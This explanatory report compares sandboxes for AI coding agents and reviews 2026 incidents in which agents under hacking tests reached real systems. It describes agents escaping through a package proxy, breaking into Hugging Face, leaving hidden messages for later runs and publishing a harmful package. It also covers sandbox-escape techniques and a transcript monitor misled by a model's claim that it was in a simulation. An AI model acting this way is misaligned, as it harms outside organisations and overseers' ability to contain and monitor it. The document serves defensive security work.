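Agents run many short commands, so a delay before each one adds up. Sandlock, a research sandbox for Linux, is designed to keep that delay small. It enforces fixed rules with Landlock and a system-call filter, and uses a separate supervising program only for decisions that depend on what the code is doing, such as which web address it requests.

Wang and Zheng (2026) found that Sandlock added about 5 ms to start-up time on an ordinary workstation. Printing one line of text in Sandlock took about 6 ms in total, 44 times faster than in a Docker container. Their comparison table lists roughly 100 ms for Firecracker and 200 ms for gVisor, but they timed only Sandlock, Docker and a program with no sandbox, so the other figures are rough guides.

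If the agent runs 60 commands while fixing the bug, Sandlock would add about 0.3 seconds in total. Starting a new microVM for each command, at 100 ms each, would add about 6 seconds. Docker Sandboxes instead starts one microVM and keeps it open for the whole session, so start-up time is a weak reason to choose an OS-level sandbox over it.

The low overhead is more useful when each command needs different limits. With Sandlock, the installer could have network access but no access to the source code, while the test run could read the code but not use the network. Doing this with microVMs would require at least two, as in the Cloud Run version of the bug fix.

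Sandlock passed all ten of its designers' checks, which covered forbidden files, hosts and resource use. They confirm that the rules work, but none tested a kernel exploit, and the threat model excludes kernel flaws. Wang (who works for the company behind Sandlock) and Zheng themselves recommend a microVM for hostile customers on shared machines. Sandlock's memory limit is also better suited to stopping accidental overuse than deliberate attempts to exhaust the machine.

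A microVM also has drawbacks unrelated to speed. On a Mac it usually runs Linux, so the agent cannot test a native Mac application inside it. The developer may also have to reinstall tools, log in again and work out how to open a web page that the agent is serving from inside the sandbox.

### How many developers use a sandbox

These inconveniences may help explain why many developers don't use a sandbox. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Among the agent users, 26 (38%) were using a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never used one. Twelve of the current sandbox users ran Docker Sandboxes, nine used a full virtual machine and seven ran nono.

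Among the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it and 11 did not know of a good option. Only four had looked into it and found it too difficult, so installation trouble does not seem to have been the obstacle for most of this group. Among the 33 current and former users, the most common complaints were setting everything up from scratch and networking, with eight mentions each.

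The sample is small and unusual. Prasakis recruited people through professional contacts, a Zurich start-up community and a Georgia Tech course, and a third of the agent users worked in security. Prasakis therefore expects the true share of sandbox users to be well below 38%.

The survey's wording, however, may have led it to undercount sandbox use. Seven of the people who said they had never used a sandbox also said the one built into their agent was sufficient. If those seven had it switched on, 33 of the 68 agent users (49%) had some protection. The survey gives a useful list of obstacles, but it can't be used to estimate how many developers in general use sandboxes.

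Prasakis used the answers to design SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs that runs Claude Code. It shares the current folder automatically, keeps Claude's login in a proxy on the laptop and makes any port that opens in the sandbox available on the laptop. Prasakis accepts the risk that a malicious agent could use these ports to offer harmful services to the laptop. The network control is a switch that blocks everything except Claude's API, with no allowlist for other sites. Nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security.

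Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel each passed 19 of 23 tests of features related to the survey's complaints, while microsandbox passed 12. The failures of microsandbox include not coming with an agent installed and not being able to open a new port while running. Prasakis designed both the tests and one of the two top-scoring products. Every test counts equally, so support for pasting images counts as much as an allowlist.

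### The bug fix in Docker Sandboxes

Clone mode makes the repository token unnecessary inside the sandbox, because the code is already on the laptop and the developer can push the result from there. A careful developer would:

1. Choose the Locked Down preset, then allow the model's API and the package registry, with a rule that permits only reading from the registry.
2. Store the model key with Docker for this sandbox alone, and leave out the repository token.
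3. Move .env files and other secrets out of the project folder.
4. Turn off the connection to the SSH agent and the shared skills folder.
5. Start the sandbox in clone mode and let the agent install the packages, fix the bug and run the tests.
6. Fetch the agent's commits, read them, and push from the laptop.

The developer should also list the active rules before starting, because kits can add destinations even under Locked Down. A rule that allows package downloads from the registry may also allow uploads, because some registries use the same address for both.

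A malicious install script can still read the source code. It can send the code out mainly through the model's API, which is how files left Claude Cowork. Docker's rules can match the path of a request, so the developer can allow only the API functions that the agent uses. The script cannot read the model key, but it can run up charges on it by making requests through the proxy.

The fix remains the largest risk to the laptop. It reaches the developer as ordinary commits, and a back door in a test or build script would run outside the microVM as soon as they ran the project. Changes to the project's automated build settings could take effect on the repository host after the push. Docker's isolation gives the developer a chance to read the code first, but it doesn't protect against these malicious changes if they skip that step.

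### The bug fix in OpenShell

OpenShell suits a developer who wants the agent to push its own work. The developer would:

1. Write a policy that lets the package installer contact the registry, Git contact the repository host, and the agent contact the model's API.
2. Add rules that permit only reading from the registry and only the one project on the repository host, then switch them from audit mode to enforcement.
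3. Have the proxy add the repository token and model key, and use a token that works only on this repository.
4. Limit the file rules to the project and the tools it needs before creating the sandbox, since they cannot change afterwards.
5. Delete the sandbox when the task ends, so that any hosts approved along the way do not carry over.

A malicious install script has fewer direct routes here than in Docker's microVM, because it cannot contact the model's API itself. It would have to go through the agent or another approved program. But Git is approved and can use a working token, so the script could use Git to push an unread change to the project. The repository host can prevent some of the damage by requiring a review before changes reach the main branch.

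| What is at risk | Docker Sandboxes, as set up above | OpenShell, as set up above |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Any program can read it and contact the model's API | Any program with access to the project can read it, but has to send it through an approved program |
| Repository token | Absent from the sandbox and its proxy | Hidden, but a script can use it through Git |
| Model key | Hidden, but any program can spend money with it | Hidden, but a script can spend money with it through the agent |
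| Other files on the laptop | Protected by the microVM | Protected by the container and file rules, which depend on a shared kernel |
| The finished fix | May contain a back door, which the developer can look for before pushing | May contain a back door, which the agent can push before anyone looks |

Much of the difference in the token's row comes from who pushes the fix. A developer could instead withhold the token from OpenShell and push by hand, or give Docker's proxy a token and let the agent push. The shared kernel is harder to change, and it matters most if the developer expects the agent or a package to attack the kernel.

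## Sandboxes built into coding agents

In some coding agents, the built-in sandbox is off until the developer turns it on, so the seven people in Prasakis's survey who considered their agent's built-in sandbox sufficient may have had less protection than they thought.

OpenAI's Codex uses a sandbox by default, and so does Cursor, a code editor with its own agent. Claude Code does not. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, uses one by default only if the developer lets it run every tool call without approval.

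The table draws on Anthropic's sandbox guide for Claude Code, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Cursor's *Run Modes*, and Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* and *Gemini CLI configuration*. Every row after the first applies when the sandbox is on and all other settings are at their defaults.

| | Claude Code, Oct 2026 | Codex, June 2026 | Gemini CLI, Aug 2026 | Cursor, Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
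| On by default | No | Yes | Only with automatic approval of all tool calls | Yes, for shell commands that can run in it |
| Mechanism | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap and a system-call filter on Linux, its own sandbox on Windows | Seatbelt or a container; gVisor optional on Linux | Seatbelt on macOS, Landlock or bubblewrap on Linux |
| Files it can read | Nearly the whole computer | Apparently not limited to the project | Most files under Seatbelt; the project in a container | Nearly the whole computer |
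| Files it can write | The project and a temporary folder | The project and temporary folders | The project and, under Seatbelt, a few other folders | The project and temporary folders |
| Network | Asks about each new domain | Off | Open under Seatbelt | A built-in list of development sites |
| Environment variables | Passed on unless the developer lists them | Can filter by name | Google's pages conflict | No filtering described |
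| Who approves an exception | The user, or a classifier in auto mode | The user, or a reviewer model if chosen | The user | A classifier, then the user if the agent persists |

According to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, Gemini CLI stopped serving individual accounts on 18 June 2026, and those users can move to Antigravity, Google's newer family of coding tools. Organisations with a licence and customers with paid API keys can keep using Gemini CLI.

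### What the defaults leave open

All four agents restrict writing files more than reading them. This protects the laptop from accidental damage, but a malicious package can still read many secrets.

By default, commands in Cursor's sandbox can read files outside the project, including the folder that holds the developer's SSH keys. The default list of allowed sites includes GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and several file-storage services. An install script run during the bug fix could therefore read a private key and might be able to upload it to an attacker's account on one of those sites. Since October 2026, developers have been able to limit reading to the project, but they have to turn that setting on.

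Claude Code also allows broad read access, but its list of permitted domains starts empty. Its proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default, and Anthropic warns that code may be able to use domain fronting to reach a site that isn't on the list. Codex starts with no network access. A developer who turns it on gets unrestricted access unless they also turn on a separate proxy feature that applies a list of domains.

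Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's own file tools, local MCP servers and hooks run outside it. If a developer blocks sandboxed commands from reading a file, Claude's file-reading tool can still open it, subject to separate permission rules. To cover these as well, Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container or a similar boundary.

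Claude Code can also run commands outside its sandbox even when a developer has turned the sandbox on. It does this by default if a required program is missing, and always does it on Windows unless the developer uses the Windows Subsystem for Linux.

The four agents treat environment variables very differently. Claude Code has no built-in list of secrets, so the developer has to name each variable to remove or replace with a placeholder. If the developer doesn't specify which sites may receive a replaced variable's real value, the proxy substitutes it for the placeholder in requests to any permitted site.

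OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes a Codex filter that removes environment variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names. Gemini CLI has a broader filter that also checks for values resembling known kinds of key. Google's configuration guide describes this filter as automatic, but Google's *Gemini CLI settings* lists it as off by default. A developer can test any of these agents by setting an environment variable to a dummy secret and asking the agent to print it from a sandboxed command.

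Codex's cloud version removes the customer's configured secrets before the agent starts work. But those secrets are available during setup, when the network is open for installing packages, so a malicious install script could probably steal them.

### Leaving the sandbox

Some legitimate commands fail in a sandbox, so each maker provides a workaround. In Claude Code, the agent can ask to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox. The user decides in the normal interactive mode, while in auto mode a classifier (a second model that judges whether a command is safe) decides. In the mode that bypasses permission checks, the command runs without approval.

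By default, Cursor sends commands that can't run in the sandbox to a classifier, a small model on its servers. The classifier can read files on the developer's machine to work out what a command does. If it refuses a command, the agent can try another approach or ask the user. Cursor acknowledges that the classifier can allow a command the user would have blocked.

Codex sends approval requests to the user unless the developer chooses automatic review. The reviewer model checks for data theft, credential searches, destructive actions and lasting changes that weaken security. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

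Gemini CLI lists the extra folders or network access a command needs, and each approval lasts for one run. This is clearer than a request to leave the sandbox altogether. It still may not be clear enough for the bug fix, because approving network access to install packages also gives that access to every package's install script.

### Hardened and administrator-enforced settings

A developer can tighten all four sandboxes considerably, and companies can impose some of the same limits on their staff.

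| Product | Stricter settings a developer can choose | Limits an administrator can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Require the sandbox to start, forbid unsandboxed retries, hide credentials | The same, plus fixed lists of domains and of exceptions to read limits |
| Codex | Make secret files unreadable, limit the network to listed domains | Which sandbox modes and approval policies staff can use |
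| Gemini CLI | Turn the sandbox on, limit reading to the project, use a proxy or gVisor | No automatic approval of all tool calls, no "always allow" option, limits on MCP servers |
| Cursor | Limit reading to the project, replace the built-in network list | Available modes, readable folders and network rules |

The administrator's column matters because developers can undo their own settings, and in some cases a project's files can too. Claude Code normally accepts some sandbox settings from a repository's files, including a list of commands to run outside the sandbox. Cursor adds the domains in a project's sandbox file to the developer's own list. According to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*, a team administrator's list replaces both.

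An administrator can make Claude Code ignore repository settings that loosen its sandbox. Developers can still loosen it themselves in some ways, because administrators can't lock most of the options that do so. For example, a developer could run all Docker commands outside the sandbox even if the company requires it on every laptop.

OpenAI's example company policy for Codex permits only two sandbox modes, neither of which gives full access to the machine. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives an example of a tighter developer profile, which hides files that commonly contain secrets and limits the network to a few domains. But it allows all of GitHub's subdomains, so source code might still leave through one of them.

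### Pillar Security's review

None of these settings covers what happens when a program outside the sandbox uses a file that the agent wrote inside it. This was the main weakness that Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel found in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity (*The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, 2026). They work for Pillar Security, which also published the analysis of 14 sandbox products.

They reproduced seven flaws over several months. In almost every case, the agent got around the sandbox without breaking it, by writing something that a trusted program on the laptop later ran or treated as safe.

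| Product | Flaws found in this product alone | Affected by the shared Docker flaw | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 3 | Yes | Fixed all |
| Codex | 1 | Yes | Fixed both; paid a bounty for the first as high severity |
| Gemini CLI | 0 | Yes | Fixed |
| Antigravity | 2 | No | Accepted both as valid but downgraded them as hard to exploit |

The shared flaw involved Docker's background service, which runs outside the sandbox and has wide access to the machine. An agent that could contact the service could use it to do things the sandbox would have blocked. Pillar gives one status and one advisory for all three products, so it isn't clear whether each maker issued its own fix. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors, which must include Google, patched their products.

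Cursor's three other flaws arose because the editor automatically looks for programming tools, reads version-control settings and runs commands when certain events occur. These features ran outside the sandbox that limited the agent, and they trusted files in the project. In one case, the rules protected version-control data only in its usual location.

One of Antigravity's flaws was similar, since the editor later acted on project settings that the agent had written. The other was in the sandbox itself. Its Seatbelt rules allowed everything they did not specifically forbid, and they did not block some macOS features that could start programs outside the sandbox.

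The remaining flaw in Codex was that it ran certain commands without asking for approval because they normally only read data, even though some options make those commands write files or start other programs. OpenAI's documentation now describes an approval mode that accounts for these options.

The number of flaws Pillar found in each product is a poor guide to which is safest. Pillar may have found more in Cursor because an editor has more automatic features than a command-line agent, or because it spent more time on Cursor. Claude Code wasn't among the four products, so the review provides no evidence about its safety. Pillar also sells software that monitors how programs on a laptop use files written by agents, so it has an interest in presenting such use as the central problem. But the makers accepted all seven flaws as real, and the security company Cato has separately reported flaws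 in Cursor.

### Whether these are sandbox flaws

Makers of coding agents generally don't promise to protect users from permissions the users themselves have granted. Anthropic, for instance, warns that a command the user excludes from the sandbox runs with the user's full access, and that access to Docker's service effectively gives access to the whole machine. The sandbox is therefore still working as documented if an agent misuses either permission.

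Google made a related argument when it downgraded the Antigravity reports, saying that an attacker would need to deceive the user or get the user to trust a repository that contains hidden instructions. It did not reject the reports as outside its threat model.

Cohen and colleagues object that letting an agent write to a project has consequences the user can't see. Developers expect a sandbox to keep the agent away from the rest of the machine, but project files often contain instructions that other programs execute. To judge the risk, a developer would have to know which programs on the laptop read those files and what each one does with them.

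The researchers have the better case on Cursor's three flaws, because the developer had allowed the agent only to edit the project, and the programs that acted on its edits came with the editor. Cursor's makers controlled both sides of the boundary and could have made them work together, as they later did.

Google's argument is stronger for a repository that already contains harmful settings when the developer opens it. Editors ask whether to trust a project partly because its settings can run code. The argument is weaker for settings that an agent writes afterwards, because the developer agreed to trust the project before those settings existed. The need for a trusted repository also does not make an attack very unlikely, since developers have to trust a repository to work on it, and harmful instructions can arrive later in a bug report or a package.

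If a Claude Code user has a rule allowing a particular command, that rule also approves running it outside the sandbox after it fails inside. Anthropic documents this, but a developer who added the rule to avoid repeated permission prompts may not expect it.

Cursor users have had similar trouble. *Clarifying the relationship between sandbox.json and required_permissions*, a post on Cursor's forum, points out that the agent can ask for network access and bypass the restrictions in the sandbox file if the user agrees. The poster found no way to disable these requests and wondered what the file was for. In another forum discussion, a user expected an approved domain to let a command run without a prompt. The reply explained that the network list and the approval rules are separate. Two posts are too few to show how common the confusion is, but both users had read enough to write their own network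 rules.

A result can fairly be called a sandbox flaw if the developer couldn't have predicted it from the request they approved. An editor running a settings file without asking is therefore a flaw, but an agent misusing Docker is not if the developer knowingly connected the agent to it.

### Protecting the files that other programs trust

One defence is to stop the agent from changing files that make other programs run code. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all do this for some files, even in folders where the agent can otherwise write. Claude Code protects many files, including editor settings, version-control hooks and the files it loads its own instructions and tools from. Codex protects a project's version-control data even when the project contains only a pointer to it, which addresses part of the problem that Pillar found in Cursor.

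Cursor protects many of the same files but lets the agent edit the folders for its rules, commands and skills. Developers can therefore have the agent record how a project works, but a malicious file could also lead it to save instructions that affect later sessions. Claude Code blocks sandboxed commands from writing to its own skills and commands folders.

A list of protected files has the same weakness as Antigravity's Seatbelt rules, because somebody has to think of every dangerous file, and a newly installed editor extension may trust a file that isn't on the list. Protecting files can also disrupt ordinary work. In Claude Code, merging two versions of a project fails if the merge would replace a protected file, and Claude may then offer to repeat the merge outside the sandbox. A developer who agrees without checking lets the merge change the protected file.

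Pillar recommends asking for approval whenever an agent creates or changes something that runs automatically. A typical bug fix needs few such changes, so the developer is more likely to read the requests. Pillar also suggests recording whether a person, the repository or the agent wrote each file, and running the editor's helper programs under the same limits as the agent. The last measure is probably the strongest, because the sandbox would limit what a dangerous file could do even if nobody had recognised the danger.

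If an agent edits a folder that is open in an editor on the laptop, the editor may act on a new file almost immediately, so reviewing the agent's work at the end of the task can be too late.

A separate copy of the project, as in Docker's clone mode, solves this if no program outside the sandbox opens the copy. Developers using a built-in sandbox may have to make this copy themselves. A container doesn't automatically create one. Gemini CLI's container, for example, uses the project folder on the laptop directly, so every change appears immediately in the developer's editor.

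A Git worktree gives the agent its own working folder for the same repository, but only partly separates its work from the main project. Claude Code lets sandboxed commands write to the version-control data that the worktree shares with the main project, though it protects the hooks and settings there. A full clone inside a container or virtual machine provides more complete separation.

For the bug fix, the developer could put a full clone in a container without any real secrets, install the packages there and run the agent with its own sandbox turned on. The developer shouldn't open that folder in the laptop's editor until they have checked the changes, including any to build scripts and project settings. If the agent needs Docker for its tests, the container shouldn't have access to the laptop's Docker service, because a command sent there would run outside all these limits.

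## Test environments that reached real systems in 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted on real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. In these tests, an agent typically has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Testers usually switch off the filters that stop a model from helping with attacks, so they can measure its full abilities. With the filters off, they rely on the test environment to keep attacks from reaching outside systems.

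The table draws on OpenAI's technical report about its own test, OpenAI's notice about outside testers (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Meta gave its account in a statement to Reuters, which Shepparton News carried. Irregular is a company that builds hacking tests for AI developers.

| Test | Network access the testers intended | Network access the agents had | Runs affected | First disclosed |
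|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | A package service only | The internet, through flaws in that service | Multiple | 21 July |
| Irregular's, with Anthropic models | None | The internet | 7 | 30 July |
| Irregular's, with OpenAI models | None | The internet | Not stated | 4 August |
| Irregular's, with a Meta model | None | The internet | Not stated | 5 August |
| AISI's | The internet | The internet | 10 of 122 | 4 August |

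### Out through the package service

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, ran agents in containers without direct internet access. Green describes the agents escaping through a package proxy. The proxy was Artifactory, which downloads packages from public registries and keeps copies, and OpenAI hosted it on its own research network. Once online, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, because they had worked out that it might hold the test's answers.

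On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's block on direct connections stopped it. The agent reached the internet only by going through Artifactory, which it could still have contacted from a more strongly isolated sandbox.

OpenAI's staff saw parts of this activity weeks before the break-in:

- **26 May:** Agents in training runs reach the internet through Artifactory. At around this time, an OpenAI team notices some forbidden internet access.
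- **27 June:** A monitoring tool detects scanning inside the research network. Staff trace it to ExploitGym but advise that the run can continue.
- **5 July:** After Artifactory stops working, staff discover that agents have administrator access to it. They take it offline and rebuild it with the vulnerable functions blocked.
- **7 July:** The hacking tests resume.
- **8 July:** Agents reach the internet again, through a different flaw.
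- **11–13 July:** Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- **19–20 July:** Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the test. Staff then connect it with the break-in, which Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July.

Many runs also shared one credential for Artifactory. Agents used it to leave one another the messages that Green described, without exploiting a flaw. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs during the July repair, but within days agents found another way to leave messages in the rebuilt service.

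OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this research environment and moved the agents' code into microVMs, the type of sandbox that withstood the agent in Trail of Bits' test. High-risk code also gets two network controls, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster, so a mistake in one shouldn't give the code internet access.

### Networks left open by mistake

Irregular's environments had open network access, although they were supposed to be offline and the models' instructions described them as offline. So the agents did not have to bypass network isolation to reach real systems.

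Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents across six runs. Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems, using basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from a seventh run in January 2026. The first search had missed a group of runs that also turned out to have internet access. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts, including training records, found no other case as serious.

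The 141,006 runs are those that might have had internet access, not those that did, so seven in 141,006 is not a failure rate. A more informative figure is the roughly six months between the January incident and the first review. The two organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed the intrusions either.

Anthropic blames its case on a misunderstanding with Irregular and a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. It admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. OpenAI learned of its case from Irregular on 29 July. Meta also attributes its case to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular told Reuters that this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed.

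US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta in a letter whether its sandboxing and detection were adequate. The question is fair even though Irregular ran the test, because a developer can ask for proof that a network is closed before handing over a model with its safeguards off.

The total number of incidents is still unclear. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that Irregular's own account refers only to "several" cases and "a handful". Irregular traces the public cases to a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents.

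In OpenAI's incident and one of Anthropic's, the fictional target company happened to share its name with a real website. Testers can avoid this by giving fictional companies addresses ending in .test, which nobody can register. The shared name would also have done no harm if the test network had been closed.

Anthropic now blames the models more than it did at first. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure, because the models seemed to believe everything they found was part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. It still thinks none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

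### AISI's test with the internet on

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, some of them aimed at real people and open-source projects. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI has found no resulting harm.

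AISI had set no network rules that would have stopped the agents, and the agents didn't try to break out of its virtual machines. The instructions listed the systems the agents could attack but not what they could use the internet for. AISI acknowledges that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. It already used detailed network controls in its other tests, and now requires a reason for granting internet access.

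An allowlist would have blocked some of the services the agents used, such as the Tor anonymity network. But much of the activity took place on GitHub, which an allowlist for downloading hacking tools would probably include.

### An allowlist entry is a running service

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that each entry on an allowlist is also a running service with its own flaws and network connections, and that an agent that takes it over can reach whatever the service can. People who write allowlists usually consider what data could leave through each entry, which GitLab argues is too narrow. GitLab applies this argument to hosted sandboxes and automated build systems as well as to hacking tests.

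GitLab recommends four measures for a package service:

1. Block functions that a program installing packages never needs, such as administration.
2. Let the service itself contact only the registries it serves.
3. Watch for unusual traffic, such as long connections or large transfers outwards.
4. Protect any internal service that untrusted code can contact as if it were open to the internet.

The second measure, in this case a firewall around Artifactory, would probably have helped OpenAI most. It would have blocked connections to unrelated sites whichever flaw the agents used, although they could still have reached the registries. OpenAI's July repair resembled the first measure and failed because it covered only the weaknesses that staff had found.

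OpenAI's technical report makes the third measure look more practical. GitLab describes an escape that took about an hour, but agents had been probing Artifactory since early May, so there were weeks of unusual traffic to notice.

For the bug-fix task, the allowlist would normally contain a package registry, a code host and the model's API. The table shows how GitLab's argument applies to each.

| Permitted service | What code can send out | What it can fetch | What else it can reach through the service |
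|---|---|---|---|
| Public package registry | Source code, published as a package, if the code can get an account | Any package a stranger has published, with its install scripts | The computers of people who install from the registry |
| Code host | Source code, to any account for which the code has a token | Public repositories, including hidden instructions and other people's leaked secrets | Build servers that run a repository's code, sometimes with internet access and secrets of their own |
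| Model API | Source code, in a prompt or an uploaded file | The model's replies and files stored in an account | Other websites, if the API includes web search |

In 2026, agents reached other systems through the first two kinds of service. During one of Irregular's tests, a Claude model published a harmful package on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. In the OpenAI case, agents used a stolen key to start an automated build in one of Hugging Face's private repositories. The Claude Cowork case showed that files can leave through a model's API.

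Lasso, a security company, got similar results with NemoClaw, NVIDIA's OpenShell-based sandbox for the OpenClaw agent. TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration* reports that a malicious package sent access keys out through a permitted connection, and that NVIDIA replied that the sandbox had behaved as configured.

If the company in the bug-fix example ran the agent's loop outside the sandbox and pushed the fix from there, as in the Cloud Run version, it could drop the code host and the model's API from the list. Only the packages would remain, and they can come from a private mirror that holds approved copies, accepts no uploads and has no internet connection during the run. As long as the mirror works as designed, code in the sandbox could not send anything out through it, and an agent that took over the mirror would still have no route to the internet. However,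 an agent that needs a new package has to wait until somebody adds it.

### Testing whether a network is closed

A script started inside the environment before each run would easily have caught Irregular's mistake by doing the kind of connection test Aident AI recommends. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation.

The script has to run on every machine the agent might use. In Irregular's tests, machines that Claude accessed as part of the exercise also had internet access, so a test run only on the machine where Claude started might have missed the problem. The script should also try to look up an outside domain name, because data could leave Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter through DNS lookups even when connections failed.

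OpenAI's containers would have passed this test because direct connections from them failed, but running the same script on the machine that hosted Artifactory would have revealed the danger. If that machine can open any website, an agent that takes it over probably can too. The tester can find this out without knowing which flaw the agent would use.

Anthropic's rules for testers include a check for unknown flaws in the sandbox. Before the real test, the model itself examines the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the attempt closely with internet access turned off, and ideally the whole environment runs inside a second sandbox.

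A tester should also check that a package mirror described as read-only rejects writes. The agents at OpenAI could leave messages in a service meant for downloads, so the check should include trying to upload a file and create a folder with the credential the agent will have.

If each run had had its own credential, OpenAI could have traced an odd request to the run that made it and cancelled that credential without interrupting the others. Separate credentials would not have stopped agents from exploiting flaws in Artifactory. On 19 July, agents in a later run found keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage and used them to regain administrator access. To keep runs separate, an operator should therefore also erase anything that agents have written to a shared service before the next run begins.

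### Alerts that stop a run

Any traffic to a public address is a reason to stop a test that is supposed to be offline. An alert on such traffic could have ended Irregular's runs within minutes of the first outside connection. For OpenAI's agents, the alert would have had to cover Artifactory's outgoing traffic, because the containers themselves contacted only a permitted service.

AISI relied on general monitoring, which was slow to detect the agents' unsanctioned activity. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July, when data left through Tor. The team then stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour.

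OpenAI staff received an alert two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face but let the run continue. The company now expects staff to pause the activity after a severe alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be misled by what the model writes. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old incidents, one that reviews transcripts afterwards missed the case of the harmful package. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place. A network alert that checks only where traffic goes doesn't have this weakness. Anthropic's separate live monitor, which can block an action before it happens,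 reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

Testers can also make agents less likely to look for a way out. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages. Some of Irregular's targets were unreachable, and in some of AISI's runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that each task has a solution. It also wants them to tell the model in the prompt not to use the internet, rather than that there is no internet, because the latter may turn out to be false.

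A bug-fixing agent could get stuck in the same way if the project needs a package that the mirror lacks. Operators would find most such gaps by checking beforehand that the project installs and its tests run with only the permitted services, and they can instruct the agent to stop and report any that remain.
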